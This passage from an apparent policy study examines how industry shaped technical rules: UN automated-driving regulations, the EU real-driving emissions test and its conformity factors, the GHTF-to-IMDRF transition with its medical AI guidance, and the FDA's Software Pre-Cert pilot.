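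Sentient Futures, another outside group, wanted the definition of "other road user" to include animals, but it had less success before the vote. Some experts asked whether cars would then have to respond to insects, and GRVA sent the idea back to the informal group for its July meeting. The draft already listed animal behaviours that a system should handle, so the immediate effect on safety may have been modest.

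### What changes when companies cannot vote

WP.29 can adopt a text over companies' objections if enough governments agree, whereas RTCA has to resolve them. In their comments, the US carmakers opposed review of the safety case before launch, prescriptive rules on simulation and several of the reporting thresholds, but they still supported adoption. In a committee where they had a vote, they would have had more leverage to demand changes before adoption.

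The industry took part even though it had no vote. OICA welcomed the drafts in January as a "certification basis" achieved in a short time, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), and in March it expressed the industry's satisfaction. Companies wanted common rules because a car designed for one market might otherwise be blocked from another. OICA's satisfaction alone does not show capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense.

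Governments also bring their own industrial interests. According to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026), China's industry ministry said the country led the drafting of the core contents, supplied data from testing and real use, and submitted dozens of technical proposals. Some of that data presumably came from Chinese companies, which hope to sell automated cars. A carmaker with a sympathetic government may not need its own vote to influence the rules. However, China plans mandatory national standards with more detailed requirements than the global text, so its government evidently did not treat the negotiated version as the most it could ask for.

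Informal groups also make voting less important. The draft terms for the next phase of work provide for six co-chairs from different regions and decisions by consensus. Most of the bargaining is over by the time a text reaches WP.29. OICA is also one of two secretaries of a new workshop on how to apply the rules, alongside the TÜV Association, whose members earn money from inspecting and certifying products. Canada, France and Japan chair the workshop, and the secretaries mainly do administrative work, but the position is still useful to both groups because they have a commercial interest in how strict the audits will be.

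GRVA has sent the guidance to WP.29 for possible adoption in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026). One July proposal would have replaced a sentence about ensuring "effective communication channels" inside a company with one about whether such channels exist. Another would have replaced the expectation that companies develop staff competence through structured training with a reference to training plans. GlobalAutoRegs does not say who submitted either proposal. The stated purpose of the first was to streamline the text, but an auditor can check that a channel or plan exists without learning whether it works.

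WP.29 is easier to study than the aviation committees because its papers are public, usually with the submitter's name and a date. A researcher could trace a clause from an OICA or ETSC proposal to the final regulation, which is impossible for the withheld pages of EASA's first report with Daedalean.

No car has yet been assessed under the rules, so whether they will make roads safer is unknown. The vote came about seven years after the framework document, when self-driving cars were already operating in a growing number of cities. In Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026), GRVA's secretary, François Guichard, says the regulation breaks a deadlock by giving fully autonomous vehicles a global legal framework. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), from the FIA, the international federation of motoring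 organisations, treats the regulation as a beginning and not as validation of the technology.

The technology has also changed during the drafting. Some companies now use a single AI model for the whole driving task, from camera images to steering. In October Japan told the informal group that such systems make it harder to see why a car acted as it did, to reproduce a failure or to find the cause of a crash. All three matter for a safety case, and for SAE's proposed root-cause analysis in particular. Japan suggested identifying the problems before considering specific requirements. The group's final drafts for the next phase are due by January 2029.

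## Diesel emissions: carmakers in the group that designed the European road test

In the UN groups, carmakers helped draft the rules for automated driving and governments voted on them. The European Union divided the work in much the same way when it designed a road test for car emissions. This time researchers could check the outcome, because they had measured diesel cars' on-road emissions before the drafting began.

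The pollutants at issue were nitrogen oxides (NOx), which irritate the airways and help to form ozone. EU legislators lowered the limit for diesel cars from 500 milligrams per kilometre (mg/km) under the Euro 3 standard to 80 mg/km under Euro 6, as the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) describes. Emissions on the road hardly changed for 15 years, according to the European Parliament's *Report on the inquiry into emission measurements in the automotive sector* (2017). Parliament set up the inquiry, known as EMIS, after Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests became public in September 2015.

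### How a dirty car passed a clean test

Until 2017, official testers measured a car's emissions only in a laboratory, on rollers. The test followed a fixed pattern of speeds called the New European Driving Cycle, which regulators had last updated in 1997. The car started cold in a room at 20–30°C, repeated a gentle urban sequence four times and finished with one faster stretch. Engines produce more NOx when combustion is hot, so a slow test with little load gave lower readings than ordinary driving.

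Carmakers also knew the test in advance and could tune their cars for it. A diesel can limit NOx by recirculating exhaust gas, which lowers the engine's peak temperature, or by treating the exhaust. One treatment, selective catalytic reduction (SCR), turns NOx into nitrogen and water using ammonia from a urea solution, which has to be refilled. Software controls how hard these systems work. In some cars they worked fully only near the laboratory's temperature range, and in others the software turned them down after about the length of the test. This let carmakers save fuel, fit cheaper parts or spare drivers some refills.

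The Commission's own Joint Research Centre (JRC) started testing cars on the road in 2007, using portable emissions measurement systems (PEMS), which analyse the exhaust while the car is moving. It presented the results to governments and companies in November 2010 and published them early in 2011. The diesels emitted two to four times the legal limit on average, and up to 14 times the limit in individual stretches of driving. The JRC also concluded that PEMS were robust enough to use in regulation.

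The published results did not name the cars. The Commission disclosed the brands later, in the Joint Research Centre's *JRC 2011 and 2013 studies on methodologies to measure light-duty vehicle emissions*, which describes the work as a comparison of test methods. So by 2011 the Commission knew diesels broke the limit on the road, but it treated this as a problem with the test rather than with particular manufacturers.

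### Who was in the room

In January 2011 the Commission set up a working group on Real Driving Emissions of Light-Duty Vehicles (RDE-LDV) to design a better test. It never turned down an application to join. EMIS counted who attended three of the group's 2016 meetings, which each had 43 to 47 participants.

| Participants | Number per meeting |
|---|---|
| Carmakers | 21–23 |
| Other car-industry companies | 9–12 |
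| National governments | 5–7 |
| Technical services, which test cars for approval | 1–5 |
| Research institutes and civil society | 1–2 |

By then the group had already finished the first two parts of the test, so the figures are only a rough guide to earlier meetings. The European Parliament concluded more generally that over half of the participants came from industry. It blamed the Commission for not seeking a better balance and for keeping poor minutes. Campaign groups lacked the resources to attend so many technical meetings. Only a few governments, including Germany, France, the UK and the Netherlands, sent anyone. The others could have done so, and Parliament called their absence maladministration.

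Carmakers wrote the text with others, including the JRC, which assessed the possible methods and, from June 2014, chaired the subgroup that drafted the technical specifications. The first version of the test offered two ways of processing the measurements. According to DieselNet's *EU*, the JRC had developed one and the Technical University of Graz the other.

Carmakers were much less forthcoming with data. Before the European Commission set the road limits, it asked the industry how much new diesels emitted in real driving and how far they could improve. It received four replies, only two of them useful, and none came from an individual carmaker despite several reminders in the working groups. The Commission relied instead on JRC data from 234 road trips in 36 Euro 6 diesels, whose median emissions were about four times the limit. This counts against the argument that regulators gain access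 to companies' expertise by joining industry groups, because the companies had knowledge the Commission needed and did not share it even after years of meeting together.

### Where the time went

| Step | Original plan | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a test method | February 2012 | February 2013 |
| Finish drafting the test | September 2013 | November 2014 |
| Apply a limit to new models | September 2014 | September 2017 |

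The drafting took 21 months instead of the planned 19. Nearly all the delay inside the group came earlier, while it compared PEMS with alternatives such as randomised laboratory cycles and computer models. The group had real measurement problems to solve. Engineers had originally designed PEMS for heavy vehicles, the first versions for cars were not very accurate, and a road test is hard to repeat exactly. But the JRC had judged the method good enough before the group first met, and most of the group supported it. The Commission controlled the agenda and could have settled the question sooner. Parliament also called the Commission's failure to do so maladministration.

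Industry also caused some of the delay. EMIS found that industry representatives kept reopening topics the group had already settled. In a letter of 18 March 2015, the European Automobile Manufacturers' Association (ACEA) urged the Commission not to hold a vote on the first part of the test, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Scandal-hit car industry in the driving seat for new emissions regulations* (2016). Six days later, the proposal fell short of the majority it needed because Italy, Spain, France, Slovakia, Romania and Hungary, which all build cars, did not support it. Governments approved it in May. The timing suggests that the six countries were helping their manufacturers, though it does not prove that ACEA's letter persuaded them.

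That postponement lasted only eight weeks. The longest delay came from a policy the Commission announced publicly in November 2012. It planned to record road emissions from 2014 but allow up to three more years before enforcing a limit, because carmakers would need to redesign their diesels. National ministers agreed the following month. Denmark's environment minister called the timetable "unacceptable" in January 2013, but the Commission kept it. Some lead time was reasonable for cars designed around the old test, but carmakers had known the Euro 6 limit since 2007, and the law already required cars to meet it "in normal use".

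### What carmakers asked for

Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, obtained the industry's emails through freedom-of-information requests. In October 2014 ACEA sent the Commission a list of amendments. The results below are Corporate Europe Observatory's account.

| ACEA's request | Result |
|---|---|
| Stop counting temperatures below 9°C as moderate conditions | Commission moved its threshold from 0°C to 3°C |
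| Ignore emissions while a cold engine warms up | Accepted |
| Ignore emissions after long stops | Accepted |
| Include less town and motorway driving | Partly accepted |
| Lower the top speed from 160 to 130 km/h | 145 km/h |
| Drop special high-speed tests for fast cars | Accepted |
| Make the use of air conditioning optional | Rejected |

Some of these changes are defensible. For instance, few European drivers may legally drive at 160 km/h. Leaving out cold starts is harder to justify, because many city journeys are short and cities had the worst NOx problem. In November 2014, Volkswagen emailed the Commission that cold starts and high-speed tests "must be deleted". It later described the email as a normal exchange of expertise.

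Carmakers lost the cold-start exemption they had won just as it would have started to matter. In December 2016 governments voted to put cold starts back into the test. The European Commission (2017) told Parliament that the change would apply to new models from September 2017, the same month they first had to meet a road limit.

### From 80 to 168 milligrams

The size of the road limit mattered more. A conformity factor is the number by which regulators multiply the laboratory limit to get the limit for the road test. In October 2015 governments approved a factor of 2.1 for new models from September 2017, and 1.5 from January 2020:

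80 mg/km × 2.1 = 168 mg/km

80 mg/km × 1.5 = 120 mg/km

The main argument for a factor is measurement error. If a car emits exactly the legal limit of 80 mg/km and the portable instrument reads 20% too high, the result is 96 mg/km and a car that obeys the law fails. Experts who advised EMIS, including some from the US Environmental Protection Agency, agreed that regulators needed some allowance to enforce a road test.

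But measurement error cannot justify factors this large. EMIS reported that PEMS added at most about 30% uncertainty compared with a laboratory, and 18.75% on average. Even 30% would add only 24 mg/km to the limit, whereas the first factor added 88 and the second added 40. The instruments had been improving, so the uncertainty may have been somewhat greater in 2015, but it was still far below the 110% that the first factor allowed. Most of the first factor served to give extra time to carmakers whose existing designs were too dirty.

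The instrument can also err in either direction. If it reads 30% too low, a car that emits about 171 mg/km will be measured at 120 mg/km and pass under the second factor. The European Parliament went further and called it debatable whether the test needed any factor at all, since some diesels already emitted less than the limit. That conclusion doesn't follow, because those diesels show that carmakers can meet the limit but don't show that the instrument measures emissions exactly.

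The Commission had wanted factors of about 1.6 and 1.2, which would have meant limits of 128 and 96 mg/km. ACEA warned that production lines might close and told the Commission that meeting Euro 6 on the road "may be impossible". It also sent a law firm's opinion that the existing limits applied only in the laboratory. The Commission held to its figures, but eleven governments, including those of France, Italy, Spain and the UK, strongly opposed them in the committee that voted on the rules. The committee settled on the higher factors about a month after the Volkswagen scandal broke.

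Germany is not among the eleven, although Corporate Europe Observatory cites a report in *Der Spiegel* that Chancellor Angela Merkel intervened for German carmakers. Some governments took one position in the committee and another in public. The European Parliament's environment committee recommended that Parliament block the factors, but the full Parliament let them through in 2016 and condemned them a year later.

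### Three cities in court

Paris, Brussels and Madrid challenged the factors, and at first they won. In December 2018 the EU's General Court held that the 80 mg/km limit was an essential part of the 2007 law and applied in real driving, so the Commission, which had formally adopted the factors, had no power to change it. *The General Court upholds the actions brought by the cities* (General Court of the European Union, 2018) explains that the factors allowed emissions so far above the limit that a road test could not show whether a car met Euro 6. The court left the factors in force temporarily so that legislators could replace them.

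The Commission responded by asking legislators to put the same factors into the law itself. Parliament wanted to end the factors by September 2022, but national governments refused to do so without better instruments. By April 2021 the two sides were deadlocked.

Germany, Hungary and the Commission had appealed. In January 2022 the Court of Justice dismissed the cities' case because the regulation did not directly concern them (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The Court of Justice sets aside the judgment of the General Court*, 2022). It reasoned that cities could still restrict traffic to reduce pollution, even for cars that had passed the test. The ruling gave the cities part of what they wanted, but the court did not decide whether the Commission had been allowed to loosen the limit.

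The factors came down anyway as the instruments improved. Governments cut the second factor to 1.43 before it took effect, which made the road limit about 114 mg/km. A JRC review of more than 550 tests then found that an error margin of 23% would be enough, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Clean Mobility*. The Euro 6e rules reduced the margin further, to 10%, or 88 mg/km, for new models from September 2023, as ICCT's *Euro 6e* (2022) sets out. This undermines ACEA's warning that cars might never meet Euro 6 on the road, though carmakers had several more years to prepare by then.

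In a 2023 compromise on the next standard, Euro 7, the Council of the European Union removed stricter test conditions for cars and vans and went back to the Euro 6e road test, after several governments objected to the cost. Under the Euro 7 law, new models must comply from 29 November 2026, according to RAC's *Euro 7 emissions standard*, and Energynomics reports that the law keeps the Euro 6 emission values for cars and vans.

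### A better case for capture

This case comes closer to Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture than any of the aviation or car-safety cases. The public-interest benchmark is unusually clear because elected legislators had set the limit and required cars to meet it in normal use. The conformity factors moved policy away from that benchmark, and carmakers had asked in writing for leniency. Governments could reply that protecting jobs is also in the public interest, but legislators had already weighed the costs to industry when they chose 80 mg/km.

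This was weak capture, because the public was much better off with the test than without it. DieselNet credits the road test with forcing carmakers to fit more robust NOx controls and greatly improving compliance. The delay probably harmed people's health, but it is hard to say how much. EMIS cites an estimate that excessive nitrogen dioxide contributed to about 72,000 premature deaths in the EU in 2012, but that figure covers all sources of the gas.

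Carmakers won their largest concession from national governments, not in the working group. Commission officials had spent years in meetings dominated by the industry and still proposed conformity factors close to what measurement error could justify. National governments, most of which had stayed away from those meetings, raised the factors. A regulator can therefore resist the companies it works with and still be overruled by politicians. The group's early drafting choices, such as the treatment of cold starts, better fit the usual worry that companies will shape the rules they help draft in their own favor.

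### The cheating that the group did not find

Researchers and regulators in the United States, not the European working group, exposed Volkswagen in 2015. According to EU Reporter, the company had used software to lower NOx emissions during tests. Until then, no EU or national authority in Europe had searched for defeat devices, which illegally weaken emission controls outside a test. The JRC had discussed the possibility of such devices in a 2013 report, but officials generally blamed the outdated laboratory cycle for the gap between test and road emissions.

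Public warnings also came from outside the group. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, published road measurements about a year before the scandal (ICCT 2014). The cleanest diesel car it tested met the limit, and the dirtiest emitted about 25 times the limit. Both used selective catalytic reduction (SCR), so the type of equipment could not explain the difference, and a persistent investigator might have asked what the software was doing.

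Volkswagen was probably not alone. A later ICCT review covered 1,400 controlled government tests on diesels that predated the road test. It found suspicious NOx levels in 85% of tests on Euro 5 cars and 77% of those on Euro 6 cars. ICCT set the threshold for "suspicious" itself, and a high reading alone does not prove that a device was illegal. Carmakers could also claim legal exceptions, for instance to protect the engine from damage, and most told EMIS that they did.

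Part of the explanation is that the group's job was to write a test for future cars, not to investigate those already on sale. Its members could agree that the laboratory cycle was unrealistic without accusing anyone in the group. After the scandal, EU legislators gave the Commission power to test cars itself and impose penalties, according to the European Court of Auditors. In 2018, governments approved rules that let independent laboratories run road tests on cars already in use.

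## Medical devices: a joint task force replaced by a regulators-only forum

Unlike carmakers, who never had a vote on Europe's road test, medical device makers once had something close to a vote on international guidance. From 1992 to 2012, they wrote it with regulators as members of the Global Harmonization Task Force (GHTF). The regulators then replaced the task force with the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), in which only they make decisions. Several other things changed at the same time, so it is hard to isolate the effect of companies losing their seats.

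### Eleven officials and eleven industry representatives

The task force grew out of a conference in September 1992 and first met in January 1993. Its five founding members were the US, the European Union, Canada, Japan and Australia. They wanted to remove obstacles to countries recognising each other's device approvals. According to Medtech Insight's *International Quality Systems Guidance Document to Be Developed by FDA*, they planned to have a first draft of guidance on manufacturers' quality systems by September.

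Berman (2011) explains in *The Public-Private Nature of Harmonization Networks* that companies were members largely because device regulators copied an earlier model. In 1990, drug regulators had set up a similar network with pharmaceutical companies, partly because they were short of resources and needed the companies' expertise. That network seemed to work, so device regulators did the same.

Regulators and industry were much more evenly matched than in the European emissions group. At a steering committee meeting in Brisbane in May 2011, the five delegations, excluding the secretariat, consisted of eleven officials and eleven industry representatives, some from large manufacturers such as Medtronic and Philips (GHTF, 2011). An Australian regulator was chair, and a trade association's representative was vice-chair. Nobody on the attendance list represented patients, doctors or hospitals.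 Critics had already accused the task force of being a "small, cosy club", according to Kenny in *GHTF (Global Harmonization Task Force) begins to realise its potential*.

A group like this can also harm companies outside it. Berman's *Industry, Regulatory Capture and Transnational Standard Setting* gives an example from the drug network, where makers of patented medicines helped write testing standards for new drugs. Regulators then applied those standards to generic drugs as well, which experts considered unnecessary. Generic manufacturers had to pay for the extra testing but had no part in writing the standards. Berman gives no equivalent example for devices.

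### From guidance to law

The task force could not make law, so countries adopted its texts into their own rules one at a time. One of the most important texts was a list of essential principles, which are requirements that every device should meet, such as having benefits that outweigh its risks. Australia put a version of the list into its medical device regulations in 2002. The task force also sorted devices into four risk classes, from A (a tongue depressor) to D (a heart valve), with stricter checks for the higher classes. Singapore's 2010 regulations use the same four classes.

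The very similar list of essential requirements in EU law is poor evidence of the task force's influence. The EU adopted its list in 1993, when the task force had barely started meeting, so the task force probably got the ideas from Europe.

The EU's guidelines on clinical evidence are a better European example. MPO's *Members Only* (2011) reports that the EU rewrote them in December 2009, largely on the basis of a task force document. Susanne Ludgate, a British regulator, had chaired the study group responsible for that document and also championed the EU revision. The FDA's rule on deciding officials is meant to prevent this kind of overlap. Industry had helped write the new guidelines, but notified bodies, the organisations that check devices before sale in Europe, often cited them when rejecting a company's clinical data as inadequate.

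### Why the regulators took over

Senior officials from the founding regulators met in Washington in February 2011 and decided to form a group led by regulators. In a March statement, GHTF (2011) explained that work on the regulatory model was nearly complete and the founding members' systems largely followed it, but the members still applied it differently in practice. Regulators wanted more detailed discussions among themselves to resolve these differences. They also thought GHTF's membership no longer reflected the world market.

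The officials' stated reasons for the change mostly concerned speed and consistency. They did not mention regulatory capture, and they promised that industry's advice would "continue to be vital".

Trade associations from all five founding members objected jointly that the regulators had acted unilaterally and "without advance consultation". A task force spokesperson told MPO that the discussion "had been foreshadowed". The associations also worried that regulators might not maintain the existing documents. In DITTA's *Global medical imaging healthcare IT industry looks beyond GHTF*, makers of imaging equipment regretted the decision and argued that industry should still have an important role.

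By October 2012 some company representatives were more relaxed. *Regulators, Industry Discuss Potential Impact of IMDRF* (Gaffney, 2012) quotes Shamiram Feinglass of the implant maker Zimmer, who accepted that closed meetings can get things done quickly but said that "at some point, the door needs to be open". Philippe Auclair of Abbott conceded that industry's influence "doesn't stop behind closed doors".

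The change did more for countries with newer regulatory systems, which had been adopting the task force's texts without a seat on its steering committee. Brazil was an early member of the forum, and China, Russia, Singapore and South Korea joined later.

### How industry still takes part

The forum's management committee is regulators-only and decides by consensus, but IMDRF (2024) expects the working groups that write technical documents to include manufacturers, academics, and patient and consumer groups "in most cases". A working group may exclude them when the work involves confidential information or regulators' own procedures, but the management committee has to justify this.

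Regulators also control the working groups. Under IMDRF's *Standard Operating Procedures* (2025), each group's chair must come from a member regulator or be an expert that regulator chooses. The committee sets the scope of the work and can replace a chair who takes it in a direction the committee does not support. A company engineer can therefore help write a document but has no say in whether the forum adopts it.

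Manufacturers have since regained some of their formal access. The forum formed an Industry Group in March 2025, according to MedTech Europe's *News from Japan* (2025). The group's terms of reference, published by IMDRF, give it up to six seats at the committee's open sessions and two meetings a year with the committee. It can propose new projects and takes a leading role in planning joint workshops. It can also supply speakers and money for training, including some training for regulators. That could save public money, but it is also a plausible route to cultural capture. The forum's procedures include no comparable group for patients.

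### Two texts on medical AI

Guidance on machine learning allows a comparison between two ways of drafting that were in use at the same time. In October 2021 the FDA, Health Canada and the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency published ten principles (MHRA, *Good machine learning practice for medical device development*, 2021). The three regulators hoped that the forum and standards bodies would develop them further. The forum consulted on almost the same principles in July 2024 and finalized them in January 2025. Al-Faruque and Mezher (2025), in *IMDRF finalizes good machine learning practice, software risk documents*, call the final principles "practically identical" to those of 2021. In its introduction, the forum also discusses generative AI and warns that device makers may build on foundation models they do not control.

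The other text came from two standards bodies, the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI) in the US and the British Standards Institution (BSI). In a 2020 white paper, they concluded that companies needed help applying ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, to AI. AAMI published a first version as a consensus report in 2022, and the two bodies issued a joint text, 34971, in May 2023. FDA staff regularly sit on AAMI committees, under the rules that govern official participation. But BSI's *Application of BS EN ISO 14971 to machine learning in artificial intelligence* (2023) does not name either committee's members, so readers cannot tell how much the regulators contributed.

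Suppose a company is developing software to find pneumonia in chest X-rays. In its training images, the sickest patients were usually X-rayed in bed with a portable machine, so the software has learned to recognise the machine instead of the disease. BSI describes a similar failure in software that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background.

IMDRF's *Good machine learning practice for medical device development* (2025) would help the company notice the problem. It recommends test data that are independent of the training data, taking account of patients, sites and how the data were collected. Testing at hospitals that use their machines differently should reveal the flaw. But the principles do not specify how many hospitals to include or what to do about a bad result.

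With 34971, the company would work through the risk process in roughly this order:

1. **Identify the hazard.** The network may respond to the type of machine and miss the disease.
2. **Trace how it could cause harm.** A patient with pneumonia has an X-ray on a fixed machine, the software finds nothing, and a doctor sends the patient home.
3. **Estimate and evaluate the risk.** Engineers and clinicians judge how likely this is and how badly it could hurt someone, then decide whether the risk is acceptable.
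4. **Control it.** The company might collect more varied images, retrain the network and report its accuracy separately for each type of machine.
5. **Check what remains.** The company weighs the remaining risk against the benefits and keeps monitoring the software after release.

This is much closer to what an engineer needs for day-to-day work. But it does not set a threshold for acceptable risk, because ISO 14971 lets manufacturers choose their own criteria and 34971 does not change that.

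| | Machine-learning principles | AAMI/BSI 34971 |
|---|---|---|
| First published version | October 2021 | 2022, after a 2020 white paper |
| Later version | January 2025, from the forum | May 2023, from AAMI and BSI jointly |
| Length | 9 pages | 33 pages |
| Price | Free | About €274 |
| Regulators' use | Three regulators wrote it and the forum adopted it | FDA recognised the 2022 version |

Neither method was clearly faster. Three regulators working alone published first, but the forum then took 39 months to adopt a text that hardly changed. AAMI and BSI went from a white paper to a much more detailed joint guide in about three years, but they needed agreement between only two national bodies, whereas the forum had eleven members. ISO's *Medical devices* (2025) shows that an international version of the guide was still a draft in August 2025.

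The difference in detail was partly deliberate. The regulators offered their principles as a call for standards bodies and others to do more, and 34971 has an annex that adapts the forum's risk categories for medical software. The forum can also write at length, as in its draft *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), which runs to more than thirty pages and includes appendices on evaluation metrics and labelling.

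Adoption is harder to compare because the word means different things for the two texts. AAMI (2023) reports that its consensus report was the first AI-related guidance to receive FDA recognition, which lets a manufacturer cite it as part of the evidence in an application. The forum instead asks its members to assess how far they have implemented each document, and a text counts as "implemented" if a regulator follows all its relevant elements (IMDRF, 2026). Self-assessment works reasonably well for concrete guidance such as the forum's terms for reporting adverse events, which Pugh and Loh (2026) list among its most widely adopted guidance. It is less informative for broad principles such as "multi-disciplinary expertise", because few regulators would say they don't follow them.

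The regulators' text is the more open of the two. A patient group can read the principles for free, and the forum publishes the membership of its working groups. The patient group would have to buy 34971 to read it, and ask BSI which organisations sat on the British committee. Nobody has measured whether either text makes devices safer.

### Did removing industry make a difference?

The AI texts can't be used to answer this question, because both appeared long after the task force closed. They also had different purposes, and the forum's technical groups usually include manufacturers.

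Comparing the task force with the forum is not much more informative, because the forum started with a finished regulatory model, new member countries and easier tasks. Medtech Insight's *With Transition To IMDRF, Focus Shifts To Convergence On Discrete Regulatory Practices* reports that the forum chose practical problems that countries could solve without changing their laws. If the forum's guidance spread faster, any of these differences could be the reason.

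Early speed illustrates the difficulty. The forum released its first proposed document, on organisations that audit manufacturers, about eight months after its first meeting. The task force had planned its own first draft on almost the same schedule in 1993, so the forum may have been quick simply because new bodies start with energy and a manageable task.

After regulators took away manufacturers' share in decisions, manufacturers kept offering help and asked for more chances to give it. Companies want common rules enough to contribute without a vote, as they also do in the UN vehicle groups. A regulator that needs technical advice therefore has less reason to offer manufacturers a seat on the deciding committee in return.

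A fairer test would compare the forum's working groups that admit industry with those that do not. Researchers could measure how long each group took, how much its draft changed after consultation and how many members later implemented the result. The groups would still differ in subject, since the forum excludes industry from those that handle confidential material. But they would share the same rules and management committee, which would remove several of the problems with comparing 1992 and 2012.

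## Medical software: the FDA pilot designed with nine companies

The international forum's AI principles are general enough for any regulator to adopt. The FDA had already tried something much more ambitious at home in 2017, when it recruited nine companies to help design a new way of regulating medical software. Under this scheme, it would examine the developer closely and each product less. The scheme never became a rule, but a narrower idea from the same period became law. It lets a company agree on future updates with the FDA in advance.

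### Why software fits device law badly

The American system for regulating medical devices dates from 1976 and sorts them by risk. For a moderate-risk device, a company usually files a 510(k), a submission showing that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. If nothing similar exists, the company can file a De Novo request to have the device classified as a new type. Once the device is on sale, the company needs another 510(k) for any change that alters its intended use or could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness.

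Hardware makers typically modify a device every few months or years, while software developers do so every few weeks or months, according to the FDA's *Software Precertification Program* (2019), the working model for the pilot. The FDA aims to decide on a 510(k) submission within 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for the company. A developer that improved a diagnostic app every month could therefore finish several versions before the FDA cleared the first.

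Many updates don't need a new submission. The FDA (2019) explained in a companion document on the pilot's legal basis that a company can usually strengthen an existing safety control without one. The difficulty is mostly with updates that change how well the software does its medical job, such as retraining a model on new scans. Delaying these updates can also be unsafe if the old version misses disease that the new one would find.

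### Nine companies out of 103

The FDA announced the Software Precertification Pilot Program, or Pre-Cert, in July 2017. In its launch notice, *Fostering Medical Innovation* (2017), the agency promised to work with the chosen companies on the criteria for precertification. In return, the companies had to share their internal quality measures, supply data on products already in use, and accept visits from officials.

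According to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, 103 companies applied. The FDA chose Apple, Fitbit, Johnson & Johnson, Pear Therapeutics, Phosphorus, Roche, Samsung, Tidepool and Verily. It had a legal reason to stop at nine, since the Paperwork Reduction Act requires an agency to get approval from the White House budget office before collecting identical information from ten or more people or companies.

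Under the FDA's engagement plan, each company collected its own measures of quality and worked with FDA staff to decide what to collect and to combine the results. But the FDA wrote the scheme itself, and anyone could comment on its drafts. It published three versions of the working model between April 2018 and January 2019, and planned to read new comments about every two weeks. This process was far more open than EASA's work with Daedalean, although RAPS (2018) counted only eleven submissions on the second version.

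The launch notice calls companies the FDA's "customers" and says the pilot is meant to reduce the time and cost of bringing software to market. The working model includes a table of expected benefits with a column for venture capitalists. This suggests that the FDA was thinking about the companies' problems from early on, but it doesn't prove regulatory capture, since faster access can also help patients.

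### How precertification would have worked

Suppose a company makes an app that detects irregular heartbeats. Under the 2019 working model it would have gone through four steps:

1. **Appraisal of the company.** FDA staff examine how the company designs, tests and maintains its software in general. They might ask how quickly it fixes reported defects, or how often it has to withdraw an update. A company that passes is precertified.
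2. **Choice of route.** The company describes what the app does and who will use it, and the FDA works out how much harm a mistake could cause. In the long run, the FDA wanted precertified companies to sell lower-risk products without any prior review, though it expected to need a new law for this.
3. **Shorter review.** If the app does need a review, the company submits evidence specific to it, such as how accurately it recognises irregular heartbeats in patients. The FDA already knows about the company's general procedures from the appraisal.
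4. **Monitoring after sale.** The company tracks safety problems, technical performance and users' experience, and the FDA uses the data to check that the app still works as intended.

The FDA insisted that precertified companies' products would have to meet the same legal standard of safety and effectiveness as any other company's. It proposed to collect some of the evidence at a different time and to reuse it.

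The scheme relied on the premise that companies with good processes make good products. DO-178 relies on a similar premise, but the developer has to show that it followed the process for each piece of software. Under Pre-Cert, one appraisal of a company would have counted towards many products, including some it had not yet designed.

### Testing the scheme against normal review

In 2019 the FDA started comparing the new route with ordinary review. Its test plan had two parts, and in both of them products still had to pass ordinary review before they could go on sale (FDA, 2019).

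The first part used submissions the FDA had already reviewed. Staff cut each submission down to what a precertified company would have to send and gave it to experienced reviewers with a summary of an appraisal. The reviewers generally said they could reach a decision. In July 2019, the FDA concluded that the approach was feasible.

That result was weak evidence. The appraisal summary was a mock-up based on visits to the pilot companies and on public comments, so it did not describe the company behind each product. Mulero (2019) reported in *FDA Validates Streamlined Review of SaMD Under PreCert Pilot* that the FDA picked the submissions at random from different product areas. But the FDA did not say in its update how many submissions it picked or whether any were for products it had turned down. Without rejected products, the test could not show whether a shorter review would catch a bad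 product.

Bradley Merrill Thompson, a lawyer who specialises in FDA matters, made a related criticism in Lovett's *FDA releases midyear update on PreCert's Test Plan*. He argued that the FDA was checking that a procedure could work, and had mostly repackaged the information it always received. Corey McCann, chief executive of Pear Therapeutics, was more positive and expected the programme to help Pear demonstrate the quality of its processes. Pear had just become the first participant to submit a product, an insomnia treatment called Somryst.

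The second part of the plan was a better test. FDA teams with at least five kinds of expert appraised real companies, spending three or four days on each. When a company then filed an ordinary submission, staff hid the parts that the appraisal was meant to replace. A separate team tried to judge the product from the rest and could ask to see hidden material. If the team kept needing the same items, the FDA would know what the appraisal had failed to cover.

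The FDA's *Developing the Software Precertification Program* (2020) reported that the hidden information reviewers needed varied from case to case, and the agency had not yet worked out why. Although companies had plenty of data on how people used their products and how well the software ran, the agency had trouble finding measures of whether software improved patients' health, which is half of what "safe and effective" means.

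By 2022 the FDA was less positive about the first part too. Reviewers could work with a bare statement that a company was precertified or with a full report on its appraisal, but a summary raised more questions than it answered, particularly for reviewers who had not seen an appraisal themselves.

Even a much larger test might not have settled whether good companies reliably make good products. To find out, researchers would have to include companies with poor practices and see whether their software was worse. The FDA had required its nine participants to have a record of good quality, so they were a poor sample for this purpose. (The volunteers who joined the tests in 2019 may have been more varied.)

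### Objections from senators, lawyers and researchers

In October 2018, three Democratic senators, Elizabeth Warren, Patty Murray and Tina Smith, asked the FDA what legal authority it had for the pilot and whether it would need more to precertify companies afterwards. MedTech Dive reported that they were concerned about the pilot's heavy reliance on software standards and later data to shorten or eliminate review before sale. Doubts about the FDA's authority were not limited to people who wanted stricter rules, since the Clinical Decision Support Coalition, an industry group, had also questioned it, according to the law firm Epstein Becker Green.

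The FDA responded in January 2019 that it would run the next phase through the existing De Novo process. Bakul Patel, who led its digital health work, maintained that the agency's existing powers were enough for a pilot. The senators sent a second letter more than a year after their first, asking whether De Novo was an appropriate legal basis and whether appraisals and real-world data could protect the public, MedTech Dive reported.

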